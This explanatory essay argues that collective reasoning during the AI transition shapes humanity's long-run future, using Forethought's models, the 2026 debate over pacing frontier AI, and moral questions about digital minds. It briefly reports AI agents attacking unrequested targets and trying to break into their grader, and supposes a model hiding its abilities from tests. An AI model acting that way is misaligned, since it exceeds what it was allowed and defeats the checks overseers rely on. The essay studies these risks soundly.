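# Collective reasoning and the long-run value of a future transformed by AI

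## The claim, its terms and the argument for it

Collective epistemics is how well a society forms accurate beliefs, reasons about facts and values, and uses the results in its decisions. The term comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Over the past few years, some researchers have argued that collective epistemics will matter more than usual during the AI transition, the period in which AI systems take over most of the work people do now, including research and advice. They expect societies to face decisions in that period that could have very long-lasting effects. They also expect AI to make people better or worse at thinking those decisions through.

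Whether AI systems should have legal rights is one such decision. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, named it in spring 2026, along with how to divide resources in space and how to handle misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended). Suppose a legislature must vote on a bill that would let AI systems own property and refuse deletion. In a well-informed society, the legislators have the best available evidence on whether such systems have experiences, and are told honestly how weak it is. They know which companies would profit from each answer. People who disagree about the moral status of machines have heard each other's arguments, and the legislature writes a law that it can revise.

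In a badly informed society, the same vote takes place after many voters have spent years talking to companion chatbots that flatter them, and others have heard only from firms for which AI rights would be a cost. Few people trust the scientists who study the question. Either passing or rejecting the bill could be a grave mistake. If AI systems can suffer and have no protection, the harm grows with every copy a company runs. If they cannot suffer, or if their aims conflict with people's, property rights could give them wealth and power for no good reason. The well-informed legislature might still get the answer wrong, because nobody today knows how to determine whether a machine has experiences, but it is more likely to be right and to notice if it is wrong.

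### What collective epistemics includes

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden sets the demanding standard that the people or AI systems who make a society's important decisions should have informed, unbiased beliefs that account for as much of the available evidence as is practical. Knowledge that never reaches a decision-maker does not count towards this standard. Several abilities contribute to meeting it, and a society can have some without the others.

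Accuracy is whether people's beliefs are true. Calibration is whether their confidence matches how often they are right. A forecaster who gives a probability of 80% to each of a hundred predictions is well calibrated if about eighty of them come true. Someone who knows very little can also be well calibrated if they express little confidence in their beliefs.

AI advice can damage calibration, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Participants with access to AI almost stopped declining. They answered correctly about a third as often as participants without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties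 for errors restored some of their caution, but far from all of it. Because of how the questions were chosen, the fall in accuracy doesn't show how AI advice affects accuracy in general. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who are sure of a wrong answer will act on it, when doubt might have led them to wait or look further.

Calibration is also a problem for societies that depend on experts, because a public that hears only the most confident voices on each side can't tell how confident it should be. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI, addressed this at a United Nations event in September 2026. He asked for a distinction between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate",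 where experts still disagree. His remarks followed a former Anthropic employee's statement that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Collective reasoning also includes reasoning about values. A legislature could not work out from more data about AI systems alone how much weight their interests deserve against those of people. It would also need moral reflection, which means examining and revising one's values in the light of arguments, facts and experience. A person can think that moral reflection goes better or worse without believing in objective moral facts. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Better Futures* (2025) that a sceptic about such facts can speak of the preferences a person would have after some ideal process of reflection, instead of the correct moral view that a believer would speak of.

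The last ability is uptake, the use of knowledge in decisions. A society can have excellent science but poor uptake. Forethought's examples of powerful actors distorting what people believe include lobbying by the tobacco and sugar industries and the campaigns to cast doubt on climate science. In each case researchers had produced good evidence, but it was distorted before it reached the public or legislators. Finnveden thinks present-day societies in general reason substantially worse than their technology allows, because political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs, and he sees no reason why those incentives should go away by themselves.

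AI policy offers a current case, though a less clear-cut one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, runs to 220 pages and draws on 100 experts. It contains no specific policy recommendations, and in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) he says that efforts to reduce the risks are lagging and that it is now up to policymakers to act. The lag is partly technical, because the ability of AI systems to help hackers has grown faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. Better uptake of the report's findings would not close that gap on its own.

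AI can also damage uptake. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) separates effects on what the public believes, such as opinions growing more alike, from effects on how faithfully institutions process and respond to what the public tells them. A ministry that uses an AI system nobody can audit to make decisions has the second kind of problem, even if every citizen is well informed.

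The word "collective" leaves open whose reasoning matters most. Forethought distinguishes raising the floor, by improving everyone's reasoning, from raising the ceiling, by improving that of the clearest thinkers, and does not settle which is needed for good outcomes. The answer probably varies with the decision. A vote on AI rights depends more on the floor than a technical judgement inside one laboratory does. Forethought also mentions that an elite could keep very good information for itself while maintaining a distorted picture for everyone else, which measuring only the ceiling would miss.

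### Level and trajectory

The level of collective epistemics is its quality at one moment, and the epistemic trajectory is how that quality changes over time. Two countries could reason equally well today but be on different trajectories. In one, people are learning to check the sources of what they read, and officials are learning when to rely on AI forecasts and when to doubt them. In the other, citizens are retreating into conversations with AI systems that agree with them. In ten years, the first country would reason much better than the second.

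For a decision that comes only once, only the level at the time matters, and the trajectory determines that level. Finnveden raised the problem of timing in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). It is unclear whether AI systems will become good at analysing hard questions, such as how to treat digital minds, before or after they become capable enough to make those questions urgent. If the questions become urgent first, people who put them off because they expected AI to help will have to decide without that help.

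### Long-run value and its two factors

Long-run value is how good the whole future is, judged over very long periods and for everyone in it. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), an appendix to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell measure it as the difference that intelligent life originating on Earth makes to the universe. On their scale, extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has value 1.

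The future either contains a catastrophe this century that ruins it or does not, so its expected value is a weighted sum:

Expected value = P(survival) × value given survival + P(failure) × value given failure

If a failed future is worth zero, the second term disappears:

Expected value = P(survival) × value given survival

The two factors are called Surviving and Flourishing. Flourishing, or value given survival, is the expected quality of the future if humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control to AI. Strictly, the product should also include the chance of surviving later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that present actions do not change that chance, so it can be left out when comparing actions.

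They acknowledge that treating every failed future as worth exactly zero is a simplification. A world controlled by misaligned AI might have a little value, so they count a future as failed if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. As a result, some AI takeovers and human coups count as "survival", which they admit is unintuitive. Futures with enormous amounts of suffering are worth less than zero, and these too are included in the value given survival. The model assumes that this value is positive on average. If it were negative, a higher chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse.

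MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of survival and a value given survival of 10%, which multiply to 0.08. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001 to that product, while raising the value given survival by one point adds 0.008. This comparison depends heavily on the 10%, which is a philosopher's judgement, not a measurement. Someone who expects almost any surviving civilisation to reach a near-best future would put that figure close to 100%, and survival would then offer about as much room for improvement, or more.

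Reasoning can affect both factors. It affects survival because some disasters would be unforced errors, which those in charge did not want and could have prevented had they understood the risk. It also affects how well a society copes once something has gone wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how unreliable emergency communication and a loss of trust can obstruct the response to a pandemic, a military crisis or an infrastructure failure. It therefore recommends judging information disorder by its effect on coordination, not by the amount of synthetic content in circulation.

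The value given survival also depends on reasoning, though less obviously. A society could avoid every catastrophe and still settle for a future far worse than it could have had, for instance by misjudging which beings can suffer. MacAskill does not think anyone today can say what the best future would look like. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a condition in which society is able to guide itself towards a near-best outcome. He describes it partly as a condition in which people make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes. On this account, good collective reasoning is much of what a society needs to find a goal worth having.

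Because the factors multiply, something that improves both at once can have a very large effect. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a value of 19% if it survives, and a badly run one, with a 38% risk and a value of 1%. They use the example to make a different point, about what a narrow escape implies for the quality of the world that needed it. But multiplying their figures gives an expected value of about 0.186 for the well-run world and 0.006 for the badly run one, a ratio of thirty to one. The numbers are illustrative, and the two worlds would differ in many ways besides their collective reasoning. Still, if better collective reasoning improves both survival and flourishing, the example shows how much could depend on it.

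### The five premises

The argument that the epistemic trajectory of the AI transition will make a large difference to long-run value has five premises:

1. How the future goes depends on decisions that better reasoning would improve.
2. Better reasoning includes better judgement about values.
3. AI can change collective reasoning greatly, in either direction.
4. Early differences in the quality of collective reasoning can reinforce themselves.
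5. Some decisions of the AI transition will have lasting effects.

The conclusion requires the link from reasoning to outcomes (1), because clearer thinking would change nothing if power or luck settled every important decision. It also requires lasting effects (5). A society that reasoned badly for thirty years and then recovered could undo its mistakes, and those thirty years would hardly matter over a very long future. The premise about AI (3) is the reason to expect a *large* difference. Collective reasoning has varied throughout history, and without some new force there would be little reason to expect it to vary more now than in the past.

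The other two premises extend the argument, but some version of it would hold without them. If better reasoning improved only factual beliefs and left values unchanged, the case about survival would stand, since hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Some of the case about value given survival would stand too, because a legislature that already cares about suffering would still do better if it knew which systems can suffer. If early differences in reasoning faded instead of growing, the level of reasoning at the moment of decision would still matter, but there would be less reason to start improving it years ahead. Strong enough self-reinforcement could even replace the premise about lasting decisions, because a society getting permanently stuck with very poor reasoning would be a lasting effect, even without any single irreversible choice.

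Finnveden put forward most of this in 2024. His January essay for Forethought gave two reasons for urgency: people will soon need excellent advice on several hard decisions, and humanity's long-run reasoning may be path-dependent, meaning that its later states depend on its early direction. In August he wrote that there were "very solid grounds" for thinking AI's influence on collective reasoning important, but only "decent plausibility arguments" for path-dependence. MacAskill's August 2025 essays supplied the account of long-run value and argued that actions now can have lasting effects on it in ways other than preventing catastrophe. Forethought's spring 2026 article then relied mainly on the argument that feedback could drive collective reasoning to much better or much worse states than any in the past. Forethought published all of these texts, and *Better Futures* cites Finnveden's August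 essay, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four separate groups would be.

The conclusion concerns how important the issue is, not whether anyone can do much about it. MacAskill regards doubts about whether people can make much difference as the strongest argument against his wider case for improving the futures in which humanity survives.

### The 2026 review of epistemic risks

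*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026) defines epistemic risks as threats to people's collective ability to reach true beliefs, reason soundly and keep the sources and channels of their information in good order. The review has thirty authors, including Bengio and several researchers who have run experiments on AI persuasion. Its definition gives more attention than Finnveden's standard to the surroundings in which people form beliefs, but doesn't explicitly mention uptake. The review does return to institutions at the end, suggesting that humanity's ability to handle risks of all kinds, from AI or elsewhere, may depend on how well its institutions withstand epistemic damage.

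Yang and colleagues describe three mechanisms of decline. The first is persuasion and manipulation. People can use AI to manipulate markets or elections, radicalise others or escalate a conflict. AI can also cause harm that nobody intends, especially through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. The second is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work over to a tool. People have long done this with notebooks and calculators, but Yang and colleagues argue that offloading to AI is different in kind and risks cognitive decline. The third is feedback between people and AI systems, and among AI systems themselves, which can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. They write that this is already making ideas more alike, and that it may in time also split societies into groups with little in common.

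These mechanisms are expected to amplify one another. In one plausible chain, a person who has stopped checking claims becomes easier to persuade, and what they then write is used to train the next AI system. Evidence for each link separately would not establish that the whole chain operates, or how strongly.

The review says that AI could be an unprecedented means of improving collective reasoning, but that this "will not happen by default". This is a weaker claim than a forecast of decline. It means that improvement depends on deliberate effort, and the review looks for remedies in the design of AI systems, the way people interact with them, institutional reform and wider incentives. Forethought's article leaves the direction more open, saying that things could go either way.

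The same AI system can plausibly do both. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) considers AI agents that find, assess and pass on information for their users. Such an agent can close a gap in knowledge that puts its user at a disadvantage. But if it also solves problems before the user has put them into words, it may weaken the user's curiosity and judgement, and if it shows people only what it predicts they want to read, they may never encounter an unfamiliar view. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* opposes what it describes as considerable optimism about AI's effects on knowledge. It argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. The danger comes from the combination, because an equally persuasive system that was reliably truthful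 would spread accurate beliefs faster than any teacher.

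## How the accuracy of beliefs affects the outcome of the AI transition

The argument's first premise is that the future depends on decisions that better reasoning would improve. Some of the best support comes from unforced errors, disasters that almost nobody wants and that a better understanding of the risk would have prevented.

### Unforced errors

In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden attributes most of the risk of extinction, and most of the risk that AI systems take control from people, to unforced errors. He thinks the vast majority of powerful people do not want an AI takeover, but that many of them underestimate how likely it is. His probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. A few people might want extinction, but he strongly suspects that everyone else could stop them.

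The estimate is one author's judgement about his own probabilities. If he started at 20%, he would end below 10%, and the remainder would cover cases in which people understood the danger and failed anyway. How large that remainder should be depends on three assumptions. The first is that the true risk is higher than most powerful people think. If it were lower, better calibration would make them less careful. The second is that people who understand the danger can do something about it, such as test a system for longer before releasing it. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, a developer who sees the risk can only stop, which is much harder to agree on. The third is that people who understand the danger are willing to act on what they know even when they would lose money or an advantage over a rival.

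### When mistakes multiply

Better reasoning may also matter greatly to a society that avoids every catastrophe. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how a rich, free and happy civilisation could still lose most of the value it might have had. It might treat digital beings as property when they deserve better, or give them full voting rights and find that a fast-growing digital majority has replaced human values with its own. It might give other star systems to whoever reaches them first. It might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural.

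Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw could do so much damage because the value of the future may be the product of several fairly independent factors. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product halves with each factor added, so with five factors it is about 0.03. They also give an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because the third score is so low. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression.

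The model is meant to show why very good futures are rare. It also has a consequence for collective reasoning, provided that better reasoning improves performance on every factor. Imagine that the AI transition poses six challenges, and compare a society that scores 0.7 on each with one that scores 0.8:

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Raising all six scores from 0.7 to 0.8 would more than double their product, which represents the value of the future, while raising only one would increase it by about 14%.

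If the factors are added instead, the effect is much smaller. The value of the future is then the average score, which rises from 0.7 to 0.8, again a gain of about 14%. Whether to add or multiply depends partly on ethics. Adding is more plausible to someone who thinks great happiness can make up for a lack of freedom, and multiplying to someone who thinks a future of happy drones is worth very little.

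Correlation between the challenges can also weaken the effect. Suppose a society has a 0.7 chance of handling each of the six challenges well, better reasoning raises that chance to 0.8, and the future is worth 1 if the society handles all six well and 0 otherwise. If the six results are independent, better reasoning raises the expected value from 0.12 to 0.26, as before. If the society always succeeds or fails at all six together, perhaps because one government makes every decision, the expected value rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The society then has much better prospects to begin with, and better reasoning adds proportionately less.

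But collective reasoning could itself cause the results to correlate. Societies that reason well would tend to handle most of the challenges well, while those that reason badly would tend to fail at several. The results would then be correlated across all possible societies, yet a society that reasoned well could still expect 0.26 and one that reasoned badly 0.12. Correlation therefore reduces the benefit of better reasoning only when something other than reasoning causes the correlation.

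The calculation may overstate the effect of reasoning by assuming that it affects all six scores. Several of the challenges depend on values as well as facts, and better reasoning may not lead to better values. Others may depend on power. If a struggle between rivals keeps one score at 0.03, raising the other five from 0.7 to 0.8 nearly doubles the product, but only from 0.005 to 0.010.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

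Rivalry is the main reason to doubt that more accurate beliefs would improve the outcome. Company heads and presidents may already understand the danger and press on because a competitor would gain if they held back. In that case, more accurate beliefs will not remove the incentive to continue. The 2026 dispute over the pace of AI development is a partial test, because some of the best-informed people in the industry said publicly that it was moving too fast.

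In July, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, published an open letter about "pacing the frontier". In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to the yellow flag that makes racing drivers slow down, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

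Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

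The heads of rival companies replied quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Within three days, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

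In late September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In November, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" and said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insisted that the US must stay ahead in the AI race.

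The companies' behaviour was mixed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. OpenAI proposed that companies measure their pace by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released two new models at about the same time.

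At the end of November, Anthropic delayed a major stage of training for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

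These events partly support the incentives objection. People who said they saw the danger went on building more capable systems, and a great deal of money was at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. It sold them on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. A six-week delay is also much shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped for.

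But ignorance and disagreement also played a part. New evidence changed Amodei's view of what companies should do, and the delay followed. The president, who could have backed a common limit, did not accept that the danger was serious. His remark about winning was also a factual claim, and if the leader in AI would gain only a temporary advantage, the case for racing is much weaker than he believes. His beliefs may serve his interests, though, and better evidence might not have changed his mind.

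Outsiders also had trouble telling whether the warnings were sincere. A company head might publish the same essay whether they feared a catastrophe or wanted rules that would burden competitors. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, interpreted the warnings as commercially motivated. Better evidence from inside the companies would help the public judge their motives.

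### What shared knowledge and verification can change

Incentives depend partly on what people believe. In a simple example, two developers can each race or slow down. The prize is worth 10 to a developer who wins it alone, and 5 to each if they keep pace. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. In the first column of results, both believe the risk of catastrophe is 1% if one races and 1.2% if both do. In the second, they believe both risks are ten times as high.

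| What one developer can expect | Low perceived risk | High perceived risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both slow down | 5 | 5 |
| It races while the other slows down | 9 | 0 |
| Both race | 3.8 | −7 |
| It slows down while the other races | −1 | −10 |

At the low perceived risk, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. At the high perceived risk, a developer that expects the other to slow down does better by slowing down too, since 5 is better than 0. A developer that expects the other to race should still race, since −7 is better than −10. Each therefore needs to be confident that the other will slow down before doing so itself.

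Two competing AI developers both have to see the danger, and each has to know that the other sees it. A company that privately discovers a serious risk is in a much weaker position than one whose rivals have read the same results. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard, including a scenario in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. They escape this scenario if the laggard raises its estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. Cutting off the laggard's supply of chips does not have the same effect.

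Verification can help even when the temptation to cheat remains. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes slowing AI development as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. If either sped up, the other would probably find out through spying and could speed up too, so cheating would bring only a short advantage. MacAskill also expects most leaders to want a slower pace if progress becomes extremely fast, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever held power.

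How well this works depends on what each side can observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express uses this precedent to argue that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be very hard to verify, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. MacAskill likewise thinks that software progress is hard to regulate and sees more promise in limits on new chips or power stations, which other countries can observe.

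Amodei's embedded evaluators would address part of this problem. They would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, so they could confirm to American rivals that a company was keeping its promises. But they could not report on a Chinese developer that refused to admit them. The agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI is even weaker. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

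Shared knowledge can therefore make an agreement possible, but the parties still need some way to check on each other. Finnveden's estimate depends on their ability to do so more than it first appears to, because well-calibrated beliefs would reduce the risk of takeover much less if every leader feared the technology and none could see what the others were doing.

### When accurate knowledge does harm

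True beliefs can also make matters worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, if everyone can easily find accurate answers, a terrorist can easily find instructions for making a pathogen more infectious.

Accurate beliefs about the benefits of AI could have a similar effect on the race. In the example above, a developer whose rival slows down gains from racing if half the prize exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe. At the high perceived risk, that loss is 10% of 100, or 10, so a prize of 10 is too small to make racing worthwhile. If the developers learn that the prize is actually worth 30, each can expect 15 if both slow down and 20 if it races alone. Racing is now the better choice whatever the other does, even though both fully understand the danger.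 Whether the premise holds therefore depends on which truths people learn, since better information about the rewards may undermine the caution that better information about the risks favours.

Finnveden responds by distinguishing understanding, meaning abilities such as forecasting, policy development and philosophy, from building, meaning work such as coding, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for AI systems to be relatively better at understanding, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could help people prevent this.

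It is less clear whether anyone can advance technology and the understanding of world events separately. Finnveden thinks it may be possible because the two kinds of work often call for different methods. People who build technology usually find out quickly whether it works, and they can often rely on precise mathematical models. People who try to understand world events have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. He admits exceptions to all of this. Much knowledge also serves both purposes. A laboratory needs to know how a virus spreads to plan a vaccination campaign, and an attacker could use the same knowledge to choose a target.

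The balance also depends on how many people it takes to cause a disaster. If a company releases a dangerous system by mistake, better knowledge within the company might have prevented it. If a single malicious person can kill millions with a recipe, improving the knowledge of a billion well-meaning people helps only if it also improves their defences. Finnveden's claim that most extinction risk comes from unforced errors relies on those defences holding. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for protecting people from misused AI, but this would not justify publishing everything. A society with good collective reasoning would need to judge which findings to share widely and which to restrict, without giving officials an excuse to hide their mistakes.

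### Whose reasoning matters

Finnveden cares especially about AI companies and governments because he expects them to make many of the most consequential decisions when very capable systems first appear. Forethought distinguishes raising the ceiling, which helps the clearest thinkers reason better, from raising the floor, which helps everyone do so. This distinction helps show when Finnveden's focus is right.

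The ceiling determines the outcome when a few people have to make a hard technical judgement. For example, a company's tests might suggest that a new model is hiding some of its abilities, and only a dozen researchers might be able to interpret the results. If they wrongly conclude that the tests are faulty, the company may release a dangerous system. A better-informed public would not help, because it would not have seen the results. Anthropic's decision about when its safeguards would be good enough to resume training is somewhat similar, although outside evaluators can now check parts of its work.

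The least careful actors matter more when any one of many actors can cause the disaster. If ten developers each have an independent 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the probability that all ten avoid it is about 90%. Eliminating the risk at one developer raises this to only 91%, while halving the risk at every developer raises it to 95%.

Military commanders may be in a similar position. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a conflict. Analysts could work these out in advance, but the lessons would have to reach the officers who use the systems, because one badly informed commander could be enough to start a war.

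Voters matter most when a decision needs to bind everyone. Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough and that only a law can ensure the whole industry complies. In the United States, that requires politicians who will pass such a law and keep it in force after the next election. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, while the president has dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax. If most voters agree with the president, even a company head and a legislator who understand the risk perfectly may be unable to impose a common limit. If voters greatly overestimate the risk, they may demand a ban that deprives people of new medicines for little gain in safety.

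## Whether better reasoning leads to better values

People who understand AI perfectly could still use it for bad ends. The argument's second premise is that better reasoning includes better judgement about values, so a society that learns to reason well would also tend to want better things. How plausible this is depends on the kind of mistake the society is making.

### Errors of fact, inference and value

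Suppose a society runs a billion digital minds, computer programs that may or may not be able to suffer. They answer letters and design medicines. The law treats them as property, and their owners delete them when the work is done.

This could be a factual error. People may believe that digital minds feel nothing when they do suffer, and better science would correct them. It could also be an error about what follows from people's own values. They may think it wrong to torment any creature that can suffer, and accept that digital minds probably can, without having connected the two beliefs. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse call such errors "transparent", because people recognise them once someone points them out. Or the error could lie in the values themselves. People may know that digital minds suffer, reason consistently, and still hold that only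 biological humans matter.

Better reasoning would clearly help with facts and inferences. This is valuable because many disputes that look moral are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. It is much less clear that better reasoning would change the mind of someone who thinks only biological humans matter morally.

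In practice the errors overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in "No Easy Eutopia" that people might come to see digital minds as mere tools because the belief is convenient, perhaps helped by AI advisers whose training was biased toward that view. This would be a factual error, but more data might not correct it, because the interests of the digital minds' owners would affect how everyone interpreted it.

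### Why moral error is likely

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that present-day Western society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility, and his standard example is slavery.

One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Almost every past society discriminated brutally, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. He thinks it would be surprising if his own generation were the first without such a blind spot, particularly as its parents grew up taking racial segregation for granted.

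The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems that better reasoning leads to better values. People today judge the past by today's values, so they would think their ancestors' values were worse however values had changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it is trivially true that values have moved towards modern ones. Williams writes for moral realists, who believe there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Someone who doubts that could accept his whole history and conclude only that values change.

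His other argument doesn't depend on history. Suppose a person is 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not catastrophically wrong, including their country's treatment of prisoners, of animals and of the distant poor. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, which leaves about a 54% chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe.

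Williams regards this figure as conservative, partly because some mistakes exclude each other. A country cannot punish its criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 54% to 75%. But mistakes can also occur together, since a society that thinks carefully about prisons may think carefully about animals too. If all 15 judgements were right or wrong together, the chance would fall to 5%. The argument therefore depends on there being a fair number of issues on which a society could go wrong independently. Williams lists many, and thinks there may be others that nobody has raised.

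Mistakes about beings whose moral status is doubtful can do great harm when there are many of those beings. Williams considers the possibility that a pig is only a hundredth as conscious as a person and that killing it is a hundredth as wrong. Slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year, as the United States does, would then be comparable to killing a million people. By the same arithmetic, if digital minds were only a thousandth as conscious as people, deleting a billion of them a year would also be comparable to killing a million people.

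A society can also err by being too cautious, for example by giving up medicines to protect programs that feel nothing. Even full knowledge of what digital minds feel would leave some of the largest questions open. Suppose a society creates a trillion digital minds, each of which lives happily for the length of one task and then stops. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if its wellbeing is below that threshold. If each short life has a wellbeing of 2 and the threshold is 5, the trillion lives add 2 trillion in value on the total view and subtract 3 trillion on the critical-level view.

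Such cases support the claim in "No Easy Eutopia" that even a rich, free and happy civilisation can lose most of its potential value through one wrong answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a future as less than half as good as the best if an even chance of the best or extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Many people in a free and happy civilisation would reject that gamble. But the disagreement over the trillion short lives doesn't depend on accepting it, because that disagreement is about whether those lives make the world better at all.

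### Whether people who reflect would agree

These errors would matter less if reflection tended to correct them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would eventually converge on an accurate moral view and be motivated to act on it, even if nothing else stood in their way.

People with different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to end once a society has enough of them and turns to what it values for its own sake. For example, people who value pleasure might design digital minds that exist in unbroken bliss and want nothing, while people who value the satisfaction of preferences would see little point in minds with hardly any preferences to satisfy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move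 much further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

Moral progress is another reason for hope, since attitudes to slavery and the position of women have improved in much of the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer explanations that would not apply in a future with advanced AI. Liberal values may have spread through luck, or because they suit industrial economies that depend on human labour, or because countries that trade with each other benefit from conforming. Mistreated people also brought about much of the progress by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't protest, and companies could design digital minds never to complain.

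MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider what follows if moral realism is true, and what follows if it is false.

If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view for careful thinkers to converge on. But that view might be very far from what people want. For example, it might require a society to give up most of its wealth for the sake of digital minds. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be somewhat averse to it. If they are right, people might avoid learning the moral truth because it would move them to act against their interests. Externalists think a person can accept that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If they are right, a whole society could believe that tormenting its digital minds was wrong and still do it.

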